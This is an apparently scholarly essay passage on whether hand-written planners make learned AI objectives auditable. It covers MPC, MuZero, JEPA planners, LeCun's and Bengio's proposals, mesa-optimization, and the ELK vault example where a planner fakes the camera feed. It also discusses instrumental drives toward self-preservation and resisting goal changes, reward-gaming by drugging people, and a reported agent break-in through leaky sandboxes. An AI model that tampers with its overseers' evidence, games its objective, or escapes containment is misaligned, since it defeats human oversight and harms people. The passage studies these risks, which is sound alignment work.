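In ordinary MPC, engineers write both the cost and the world model. Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, showed how to learn them by differentiating through the planner. The basic case has a quadratic cost and linear dynamics,

$$\min_{\tau} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2} \tau_t^\top C_t \tau_t + c_t^\top \tau_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = F_t \tau_t + f_t,$$

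where τ joins the state and the action in one vector, and C, c, F and f are parameters that training can adjust. The cart is a problem of this type. The method used there, working from the last step back to the first, also solves problems with many variables. Engineers call it the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

For a system with nonlinear dynamics, such as a swinging pendulum, the solver starts with a trial plan. Near the states this plan passes through, it approximates the dynamics with a linear function and the cost with a quadratic one. It solves this easier problem, uses the solution as the next trial plan, and repeats until the plan stops changing.

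The final plan is a fixed point of the solver, so training can differentiate it without going back through the solver's iterations. This requires solving one more LQR problem, with the gradient of the loss in place of the linear cost term c. An action at the motor's limit does not respond to small changes in the cost, just as the output in the earlier example did not respond to p while the constraint was binding. The gradients are usually wrong if the solver has not reached a fixed point. According to Amos and colleagues, it often fails to reach one when a neural network supplies the dynamics.

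In tests of the method, one planner learned to imitate another's actions. In the first test, both had the same quadratic cost, and the learner had to discover the linear dynamics. It found the true dynamics from four of its eight random starts. From the other four, training got stuck in a local minimum, with dynamics far from the true ones.

They also used a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. There the learner could also learn the cost, which had the form

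$$\| w \circ (\tau - \tau_g) \|^2.$$

The vector τ_g contains a target for each component of the state and action, and w contains each component's weight. The dynamics had the correct equations, but the values for mass, length and gravity were unknown. Learning the targets and weights together was unstable, so training alternated between them. In nearly every case the planner imitated the expert much better than a general neural network did, and in many cases it recovered the expert's true cost and dynamics.

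This is about as readable as a learned objective gets, since an auditor can look up which state the planner aims for and how heavily it penalizes a deviation in each quantity. The dynamics parameters also have familiar names, but these can be misleading. In another test, the expert's pendulum was subject to damping and a wind-like force that the learner's equations had no terms for. A learner trained to imitate the expert was slightly worse at predicting the next state than one fitted directly to the dynamics, but better at imitating the expert. A parameter called "gravity" may therefore hold whatever value best reproduces the expert's actions, rather than the true strength of gravity.

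In newer systems, a network often sets the cost function for each planning problem. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), an "MPC adapter" turns the hidden states of a larger network into costs and targets for the solver. Engineers usually know a vehicle's dynamics and control limits well enough to write them down, but find it harder to choose the targets. An auditor could record every cost and target that reaches the solver, but the rule for choosing them is in the larger network's weights.

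### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns its own model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. MuZero also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

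MuZero has three learned functions. The *representation function* turns the observations so far into a vector, the hidden state. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come. For a line of play that is l actions long, the score is

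$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v_l,$$

where r is the predicted reward at each step, v the predicted value at the end, and γ a discount on later rewards (0.997 in Atari, 1 in board games). MuZero looks for high scores, so its cost is the negative of this formula. Board games have no rewards along the way. There the score consists of the value alone, which means that a network supplies the entire objective.

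The solver is Monte Carlo tree search, which people wrote. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one node at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly picks the action a with the highest

$$Q(a) + P(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)} \left( c_1 + \log \frac{\sum_b N(b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2} \right)$$

until it reaches a continuation it has not tried. Q is the action's average score so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is its probability under the policy, and N counts how often the search has tried it. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the last factor stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long.

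Suppose the policy gives two moves equal probability. The search has tried the first 12 times, with an average score of 0.6, and the second 4 times, with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 0.79 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the search tries the second move next, even though its average score is lower. The formula favours moves that the search has tried less often, and a move's advantage shrinks each time the search tries it.

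At the new node, the dynamics function computes the hidden state and reward, and the prediction function computes the policy and value. The search then updates the average score of every action on the path to that node. MuZero repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari, then chooses a move with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each one.

MuZero trains by playing games with this search and adjusting all three functions together, over five imagined steps. The predicted rewards are trained to match the rewards received, the values to match the game's result (or, in Atari, the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate), and the policy to match the search's choices. Nothing requires the hidden state to resemble the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that MuZero can learn its own version of the game, provided that this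 helps it plan accurately.

MuZero can search sequences of moves that break the rules of the game. AlphaZero used the rules to compute positions, exclude illegal moves and stop at the end of the game. MuZero excludes illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the search tree, only the learned policy steers the search away from illegal moves, and the search can continue past the end of the game.

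An auditor can print MuZero's search tree, which shows the continuations it considered, how often it tried each one, and the predicted rewards and values. The tree might show that one move scored 0.6 and another 0.5, but the reasons for those scores are inside the value network. Each node is also a vector, so beyond the first few moves it may be unclear what position the network is evaluating. In Atari, MuZero also played well without search, choosing moves from the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

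A decoder can make the nodes easier to read. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. Adding this decoder had little overall effect on playing strength. In Go and Gomoku, it showed the stones accurately in the kinds of positions that MuZero had recently trained on, but the picture became blurred after 20 imagined moves. It did worse on Atari games. In Breakout, a game about hitting a ball with a paddle, it failed to show the ball even for the current screen. Where the decoder works, an auditor can see which position the search is evaluating, but not why the value network rates it highly.

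### The cross-entropy method

Tree search suits games with a limited number of moves. A robot arm can move by any amount in any direction, so planners for robots often use the *cross-entropy method*. It consists of a short loop:

1. Draw many random action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Roll out each one in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs.
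4. Move the centre of the distribution to their average, set its width to their spread, and start again.

After a fixed number of rounds, the centre of the distribution is the plan.

For example, suppose the plan is a single number u with cost (u − 1.5)². The first distribution has centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and yields the samples −1.4, −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8. The best two are 0.9 and 1.8, so the new centre is 1.35 and the new standard deviation is 0.45. If the second round yields 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1, the best two are 1.4 and 1.6. The centre is then 1.5, which minimises the cost, and the standard deviation is 0.1.

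The method needs only the cost of each sample, not a derivative, so it works with any world model that can make predictions. It may miss the best plan, because if the distribution narrows around a mediocre solution early on, later rounds will draw few samples from anywhere else.

### Planning toward a picture

Robots rarely come with a score to maximize. In the JEPA family (for joint-embedding predictive architecture), the user specifies the task with a picture of the desired outcome. The latent planner described earlier is of this kind, with an encoder that produces the vectors and a predictor as its world model. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, write the cost as

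$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \alpha_k \, \| \hat z_{t+k} - z_g \|^2,$$

where ẑ is again a predicted vector and z_g the goal's vector, H is the horizon, and α is the weight of each step. The earlier formula counts only the last step, as many planners do.

V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, does this with a real robot arm. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained the encoder on a large collection of videos and froze it. They then trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, without task or success labels. Each action is seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The cost is the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal representations, each of which contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 (about 360,000) numbers.

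In a comparison with another world model, the planner looked only one action ahead. It drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. For longer tasks, people supplied intermediate goals. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot received three pictures, showing the object in its grip, the object near its destination and the final scene, with a fixed number of steps for each. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

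Planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate. For deterministic environments, *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* proves a limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one. This limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the guarantee is weaker for longer plans.

DINO-WM follows the same scheme with DINOv2, a frozen encoder trained on 142 million images. LeWorldModel learns its encoder and predictor together, so the encoder could eliminate prediction errors by turning every image into the same vector. The model would then be useless for planning, because every plan would appear to reach the goal. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a second training term that spreads the vectors out in a Gaussian distribution. The model has 15 million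 parameters, represents an image with 192 numbers and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

In all three systems, an auditor can read the distance formula, look at the goal picture and check any limits on the actions. In V-JEPA 2-AC, for instance, no action may move the gripper more than about 13 centimetres. The auditor can also record every candidate plan with its predicted score, but can't tell from the score alone whether a plan rates badly because the cup would be in the wrong place or because the lighting would look different.

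Maes and colleagues trained simple linear models to estimate physical quantities from LeWorldModel's vectors in a task where the agent pushes a block. The estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's true location and 0.90 with its angle, so the vectors contain information about both. These correlations don't show how much each quantity contributes to the distance.

The distance can also be learned. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) write in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* that the usual latent distance can have many local minima. In one of their environments, a wall with a single door separates the agent from its goal, and a spot just behind the wall may look close to the goal even though the way through the door is long. They trained the encoder so that the distance between two vectors approximates the number of steps from one state to the other, which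 makes the distance in the planner's objective a learned estimate of the steps remaining. With large steps, their best version reached the goal in 96% of trials, against 89% for the best standard JEPA. With small steps, the rates were 71% and 55%.

Most of these systems keep their weights fixed during use, but AdaJEPA compares its prediction with what the camera shows after each action and adjusts the last layers of its encoder and predictor. This nearly doubled its success with objects of unfamiliar shapes. Since the encoder determines the distances used in the cost function, the cost function also changes slightly after each action. An audit done before the robot starts would therefore examine an earlier version of the cost function than the one the robot later uses.

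### LeCun's proposed architecture

These latent planners implement part of a larger design that LeCun (2022) proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores states with their costs. The configurator adapts the other modules to the task and sets subgoals.

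The cost module computes a single number, which LeCun calls discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the module. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of hard-coded rules. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

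The design needs a critic to predict costs that fall beyond the planning horizon. Suppose a robot's battery is almost empty, its intrinsic cost penalizes a flat battery, and it plans ten seconds ahead. Driving away from the charger adds no intrinsic cost within those ten seconds. A critic that has learned from earlier episodes would predict the later cost, so turning back would have a lower predicted total cost than driving on. The critic plays the same role as the value function in MuZero.

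LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a 2023 talk, divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and immutable guardrail objectives, which apply to every predicted state along the way. LeCun expects the guardrails to make such systems safe. The slides describe the planning loop as identical to model predictive control and extend it to several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level minimizes the distance to Paris. Its plan gives the level below a subgoal, reaching the airport, and that level in turn produces subgoals like going down to the street and finding a taxi.

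The system can also act without planning. LeCun calls planning "Mode 2" and proposes using its results to train a policy that chooses actions directly, which he calls "Mode 1". This is amortized optimization, as in the chess networks that learned to predict Stockfish's scores. In Mode 1, the system doesn't search for actions that best meet its explicit objective, so that objective shapes its behaviour only through training.

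An auditor of such a system could read the intrinsic cost and the guardrails as formulas or code, and record their values along every predicted path. The cost and guardrails would take as input states produced by the learned perception module and world model, and the critic would be an ordinary neural network. JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* lists every module as trainable except the memory and the intrinsic part of the cost. People disagree about whether anyone knows how to write an intrinsic cost that has the intended effects. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel do not test this, since they plan with only a task cost.

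### Which parts people write

In the table, "terminal value" means an estimate of the costs or rewards that lie beyond the planning horizon.

| Design | Solver | Dynamics | Cost | Terminal value | State representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable MPC, pendulum | written | equations written, constants learned | form written, targets and weights learned | none | written, physical quantities |
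| MuZero | written tree search, guided by a learned policy | learned | learned reward | learned | learned |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | written, cross-entropy method | learned | written distance between learned vectors | none | learned from video, then frozen |
| DINO-WM | written | learned | written distance between learned vectors | none | learned from images, then frozen |
| LeWorldModel | written, cross-entropy method | learned | written distance between learned vectors | none | learned together with the dynamics |
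| LeCun's proposal | written search, with an optional learned policy | learned | intrinsic cost and guardrails written | learned critic | learned |

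## The case that building the optimizer in makes objectives easier to audit

In every planner described above, people wrote the search procedure. Supporters of built-in optimizers expect this to help an auditor in four ways: the objective is in a known place, each action comes with an explanation, a hidden search would improve training performance less, and written guardrails limit what the system can do. These claims rest on different assumptions, and any of them could be true without the others.

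### An objective that one can query and correct

If a network learned to search by itself, an auditor first has to find its objective among millions of weights. If the solver is hand-written, the code shows where it gets its costs. Some alignment researchers think this lets developers train the cost function directly toward a goal they choose, instead of only training the whole system on its results. Developers can also require the cost function to have a certain form.

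Developers can train or constrain an objective directly only if they know which part of the network computes it. Suppose a delivery robot has a learned cost function that assigns a number to each predicted situation. People could grade 5,000 situations, such as a parcel on a dry doorstep or in a puddle, and train the function to match their grades. They could also design the function so that the cost never falls when the robot moves closer to a pedestrian, or so that it depends only on named quantities, as in the pendulum planner.

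Knowing where an agent's objective is stored also helps when its behaviour fits more than one objective. In the room where a button always lights a lamp, an agent that maximizes button presses acts exactly like one that maximizes light. But if the agent is a planner with a separate cost function, an auditor can feed that function two situations that never occur in the room, one where someone has pressed the button but the lamp is dark, and one where the lamp is lit but nobody has pressed the button. The planner favours whichever gets the lower cost, so the auditor can compare the two without the agent having to act. The auditor does have to describe both situations in a form the function accepts. This is easy if its inputs are "button" and "lamp", but much harder if its input is a vector from an encoder that was never trained on a pressed button beside a dark lamp.

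The argument assumes that each part learns the job its designers gave it, and that no second search develops alongside the built-in one. Its supporters concede that even then the learned objective may be badly wrong in situations unlike the training data. If all 5,000 graded deliveries were in daylight, the grades don't determine what the function returns at night. If the argument is right, developers can locate the objective and have good tools for making it readable, but that would not show that the objective is binding or complete.

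### Actions that come with a reason

A planner chooses the action that its world model predicts will lead to the state with the lowest cost. Comparing the predicted costs produces the choice, so an auditor who prints them can see why the planner chose that action. A policy network trained by reinforcement learning turns an observation into an action without any such comparison to print.

An auditor can also test the explanation. Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a full glass around a table. The planner's log shows a total penalty of 14 for the left-hand route and 17 for the right-hand route, including 5 for a predicted spill. The robot goes left, apparently to avoid spilling. If the auditor deletes the spill term and reruns the planner from the same state, the right-hand route's penalty falls to 12, and the robot should go right. To do the same with a policy network, the auditor would first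 have to find which weights respond to spills.

LeCun thinks language-model agents lack this foresight. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. In the interview with Manyika, he says that a pure language model produces its answer piece by piece, without search. He grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search.

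Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the same agents differently. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he writes that reinforcement learning trains them to compute the effects of their actions and select those that achieve certain goals. This seems closer to the truth for agents like the OpenAI ones that broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because an attacker has to anticipate the results of many steps. But Bengio adds that the goals of such agents are not always explicit, so on either account an auditor has no cost function to look up.

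People who make the argument from causal explanation concede that the predicted state may be hard to decode, but they expect decoding it to be much easier than working out the agent's goal from a policy network's activations. The task is at least narrower, since the auditor only has to determine which situation a given vector represents. Guei and colleagues built a decoder for MuZero that could recover recent Go positions from these vectors, but not the ball in Breakout.

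The explanation also depends on the world model and the actor staying separate throughout training. If developers trained both on a single measure of success, the world model might learn to predict good outcomes for whatever actions that measure rewarded. The predictions in the log would then justify the actions rather than forecast their results. LeCun's design assumes that the separation lasts. Some researchers find this plausible because developers can tailor each module to its job, for instance by training the world model only on its prediction errors. Others doubt it because any module with a difficult job might do it better by searching.

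Under these assumptions, the objective governs every action the system plans, and an auditor can read it to the extent that they can decode the states. The auditor would need to record the cost function with each plan, because the configurator in LeCun's design changes that function from task to task. Actions from LeCun's "Mode 1", in which a trained policy acts without planning, could not be explained this way.

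### Less to gain from a hidden search

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce learned search in the first place. They measure optimization in bits, one for each time a process halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's behaviour directly, but has to divide this effort among the N kinds of situation the network will meet. Or it can spend f(x) bits on producing a network that itself applies x bits of search to whatever situation it is in. Each situation then receives

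$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits of optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the x that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With only one kind of situation, the best x is 0.5, and learned search raises the total from 100 to only 100.25. With ten kinds, the best x is 5, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, the best choice is to put the whole budget into search, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. Learned search therefore adds more when the task is more varied.

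Hubinger and colleagues suggest that designers might reduce this pressure by writing the search themselves, so that the network supplies only the objective. The more optimization this search does, the less the network needs to do on its own. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses.

The formula alone doesn't imply this. If a built-in search adds 8 bits in every situation, the best x stays the same. The best x falls only if the built-in search does work that the learned search would otherwise do. Suppose there are ten kinds of situation, and none benefits from more than 10 bits of search. A built-in search of 8 bits then lowers the best x from 5 to 2, and one of 10 bits lowers it to 0. So the forecast is most plausible where the built-in search covers everything worth searching for. For example, a hand-written search over a robot's arm movements would do little to reduce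 the value of a learned search over what the robot says to its owner.

Some alignment researchers have turned the forecast into a recommendation that engineers build search in on purpose. They argue that if search during use helps as much as Hubinger and colleagues suppose, engineers will want it anyway, and designing it themselves would be safer because people understand and control a search better when they designed it. The search would be visible in the architecture, so nobody would have to recover it from the weights afterwards. This works only if the built-in search doesn't make the system perform worse. If it did, training would still gain from learned search, and developers would have a reason to choose the opaque design.

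Chess meets this condition, since Stockfish plays better than the network that learned to predict its scores. It is less clear whether language models do. MesaNet did worse than a standard transformer on some tasks. Its layers also only solve regressions, so it can't replace a search over actions.

Supporters make cautious claims. Hubinger and colleagues write only that written search might make learned search less beneficial, and they don't suggest that it would improve the objective of a learned search that appeared anyway. Those who recommend built-in search see it as one of several safeguards. They concede that it doesn't rule out learned search and that it would speed up AI in general, though they expect it to speed up safer systems more. If the argument is correct, a second objective becomes less likely, but an auditor still can't exclude one, because neither a known cost function nor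 a printed plan can establish that the network has no other objective.

### Guardrails that bind by construction

LeCun makes the boldest of the four claims. His slides for a 2017 conference talk describe an agent whose objective is partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable (LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*). In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with further examples, so its effect on an unfamiliar request is uncertain, whereas a guardrail in LeCun's design stays the same for every task.

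The Decoder reports that LeCun, in a debate with Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, compared such guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution gave humans. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes a talk in which he said he expected such systems to be safe by construction. In the same talk, he compared their risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

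LeCun restated the position in February 2026, in a post replying to Bengio's talk at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi (reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). By LeCun's account, Bengio had said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them drives that could bias them in dangerous ways. LeCun answered that no system can do anything useful without an objective. The two agree that language models are intrinsically unsafe. LeCun says this is because the models have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants a design in which, "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it" and must also respect the guardrails.

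Whether a guardrail binds in this strong sense depends on how engineers write it. In the Harvard slides, guardrails are cost terms, which the planner minimizes together with the task cost. The February post calls them constraints. Suppose a guardrail sets a minimum distance of one metre between a robot and a person. The robot can take a 30-second route that passes half a metre from the person or a 45-second route that stays two metres away, and each second adds one point to the task cost.

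If the guardrail is a cost term of 20 points per missing metre, the short route has a total cost of 30 + 10 = 40 points and the long route 45. The robot takes the short route and breaks the rule, even though its solver works perfectly. At 40 points per metre, the short route's cost rises to 50 and the robot takes the long route. But if the long route took 60 seconds, the robot would break the rule again. A constraint excludes the short route however much time it saves. It may also exclude every route, for instance in a narrow corridor, so the designers have to decide what the robot should do then.

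Even a constraint applies only to the distance the world model predicts. In LeCun's Harvard slides, the planner handles uncertainty by considering several possible futures and planning for either the average or the worst case. The choice matters for safety because a route may keep the robot 1.5 metres from the person on average and still bring it within 0.4 metres if the person steps sideways. Planning for the worst case would exclude this route, provided that the world model includes that sideways step among the possible futures.

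LeCun's claim therefore assumes that designers can express the intended limit in terms of the states the world model predicts, that those predictions are accurate enough, and that every action goes through the planner. If all this is true, an auditor can locate the guardrail and the system must obey it. The auditor can read it if its variables have a known meaning, as "distance to the nearest person" does. A constraint that covers every action would also limit what a second objective could achieve, but only for the harms that the designers thought to list. LeCun accepted part of this in the debate with Brown, where he said that how well a machine's morality is aligned will depend on how humans define the goals and guardrails.

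LeCun's comments on the Hugging Face break-in illustrate the difficulty. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments that should have contained the agents). He may well be right, but a sandbox is also a barrier that people wrote by hand, and this one failed because its designers overlooked something. He also said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, which fits poorly with his view that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives.

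### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio wants to keep goals out of the learned part of the system. His proposal, Scientist AI, starts with a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the predictor would have no goals of its own, and that Bengio envisions building, auditing and constraining more capable systems on top of it.

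Current language models learn to continue human text, and Bengio thinks they pick up human goals in the process, because people with goals wrote the text. The predictor would instead learn from data that distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe". *AI Safety* (2026) also mentions "consequence-invariant training", in which training grades a prediction without regard to its effects on the world. Otherwise, a model might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank.

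The predictor could first serve as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the same predictor could also become an agent. It would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. For a repair to a company's software, it might estimate a 93% chance of fixing the fault without an outage if the agent installs a patch now, and a 97% chance if the agent tests the patch first. An agent that picks the action with the highest probability would test first.

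This agent is a planner with an explicit objective, so Bengio and LeCun are closer than their exchange suggests. Both would combine a learned world model with a goal that people state separately. But Bengio pays much more attention to whether the learned model might have goals of its own, which is the question of completeness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from his nonprofit LawZero, presents a formal argument that a predictor trained in this way can predict agents and their actions without being an agent itself. The argument holds only if training brings the model close to the probabilities the evidence supports.

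If Bengio's approach succeeds, the agent's objective would be easy to locate, because it is the question someone asked the predictor. People could read it as a sentence, although the predictor would still have learned from data what counts as "harm". Bengio concedes that the guarantee covers only what an AI does of its own accord, not misuse. Someone could still remove the guardrail or tell the system to look after itself.

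### Proving limits on behaviour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system stays within limits. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can then check the proof.

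For the robot in the corridor, the world model might list every position the robot and the person could reach in the next second. The specification could require the probability of a collision to stay below one in a million. Any network could propose the route, as long as the robot moves only after the verifier has proved that the route meets this requirement.

An auditor would not need to read the network's objective, or even know whether it has one. The auditor can find the specification because people wrote it down, and the proof shows that the robot will satisfy it within the world model. A hidden objective could still influence which of the permitted routes the robot takes, so the scheme reduces the need for a complete account of the network's objectives but does not provide one. The proof is also only as good as the world model and the specification. If the model doesn't account for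 people running, the robot can hit someone while meeting every condition in the proof.

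## The case that it only moves the problem

Each of these designs keeps its search and its rules in code that people wrote, and leaves the description of the world to learned parts. Critics think those learned parts made neural networks hard to audit in the first place. They accept that one can point to a planner's cost function, but they doubt that anyone could read it or would know what to put in it, and they expect a strong search to find its flaws. Some also doubt that the learned parts around it would do only what they were designed to do.

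### A known formula with unknown inputs

The post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) predicted that LeCun's design would make interpretability much easier. A commenter called Algon asked why, since the system would still be a "big old pile of vectors" produced by gradient descent. It would now have a cost function attached, but we might not understand what that function means in the model's own terms. Researchers might recover those terms by tracing the network's internal circuits, but Algon pointed out that this is true of any current network.

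Suppose a robot's penalty rises by 3 for every unit of the 212th number in its state vector. This is a sensible safety rule if the number tracks how many people are in the robot's path, but useless if it tracks glare on the floor. An auditor who knows the whole formula still can't tell from it which of these the number tracks.

Safety engineers have a similar complaint. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) notes that designers don't usually make world models represent safety constraints or operating assumptions explicitly. A model may have learned that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but the engineers responsible for a self-driving car need to know how a drop in visibility would itself affect the car's safety, which is a causal question.

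*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that the difficulty is more basic than missing labels. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, which means the person infers them from what they see and hear. People also care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimate of it, and this includes the happiness of strangers they will never meet. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another world model, corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and to define "corresponds". Sometimes nothing corresponds to a variable, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

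Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but high ranks to worlds where a genocide happens and none of the pictures show it. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Ranking actions instead would require people to foresee the consequences, and they might lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Wentworth does think some concepts carry over to other kinds of minds. "Tree" picks out a pattern that helps with prediction, so even an alien would have reason to recognize it.

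*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the worry to a planner. Its imaginary SmartVault guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owners to operate. A learned model takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. A second model, trained on human judgments, rates that video, and a search picks the actions with the best rating. The owners can watch every predicted video before the vault acts, but a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, also leads to a video of a safe diamond.

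The predictor must represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state represents, in human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only where the video would fool a person, which is where the owners need the reporter. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

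The ambiguity in the button and lamp example recurs here in the auditor's instrument. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to remove it by rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator could earn that reward without becoming more truthful, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video and then describing that world.

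The best reply, which supporters already make, is that a predicted state should be easier to decode than a policy network's aims. Facts about states are also easier to test. An engineer can hide a diamond and check whether the reporter detects the change, but can't as easily give a trained policy a known goal. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the owners wouldn't need to understand how the tampering worked, since a single "no" from an honest reporter would be enough to reject the plan.

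Some critics accept part of this. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on systems of this kind, discussed the point under his critique of LeCun's proposal, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He wrote that even if the world model and the critic are each a mess of a trillion numbers, it matters that there are two of them and that people know where each one is, what it does and how training updates it. This seems right, and it concedes more than Algon did. But the experiment with the hidden diamond covers only the kinds of tampering that the engineer can think of.

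### What to write in the cost

Byrnes's main objection, which would remain even if every vector were labeled, is that nobody knows what code for the intrinsic cost would make such a system controllable or kind. LeCun's paper suggests what the intrinsic cost might contain, such as pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company, but gives no code for it.

He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity. Suppose "hunger" is a penalty for a low battery. If the planner predicts that people might not recharge it, then plans that secure its own power supply carry a smaller expected penalty, whether they involve charming its owners or getting access to a socket. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing others from changing the goal are useful for almost any goal. Removing the three drives would not be enough, because curiosity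 may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and a goal such as designing a better solar cell has the same side effects. Treating the system well would not be enough either, because a system that cooperates only because doing so serves its goals may stop when circumstances change.

The cost would therefore need a term for kindness. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on this, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. A robot flails around at random while its camera records. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby are experiencing joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A weighted sum gives each frame a score:

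$$S = w_1 s_{\text{interaction}} + w_2 s_{\text{joy}} + w_3 s_{\text{company}} + w_4 s_{\text{praise}} - w_5 s_{\text{pain}}$$

Engineers train a network to predict S for any frame, then freeze its weights and put the network in the cost module, so that a high predicted S means a low cost.

An auditor could read this formula in a minute, but the robot might still get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thank it for keeping the drip running. Byrnes offers this as an example, not a prediction, and says there is a practically endless number of odd cases in which the score does not match the designer's intention.

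The example involves two separate problems of generalization. The scorer has to generalize from the labelled frames to scenes that may look nothing like them, and the critic has to generalize from past costs to the costs of plans nobody has tried. Solving one problem does not solve the other. Even if the scorer would correctly give the drugged patients a terrible score, a critic trained only on cases where smiling, grateful people were followed by good scores could still forecast a good one, and the planner would act on that forecast. Alignment researchers would class the scorer's problem as *outer alignment*, which concerns whether the cost tracks what the designers intended, and the critic's as *inner alignment*, which here concerns whether the forecast for a plan tracks its cost.

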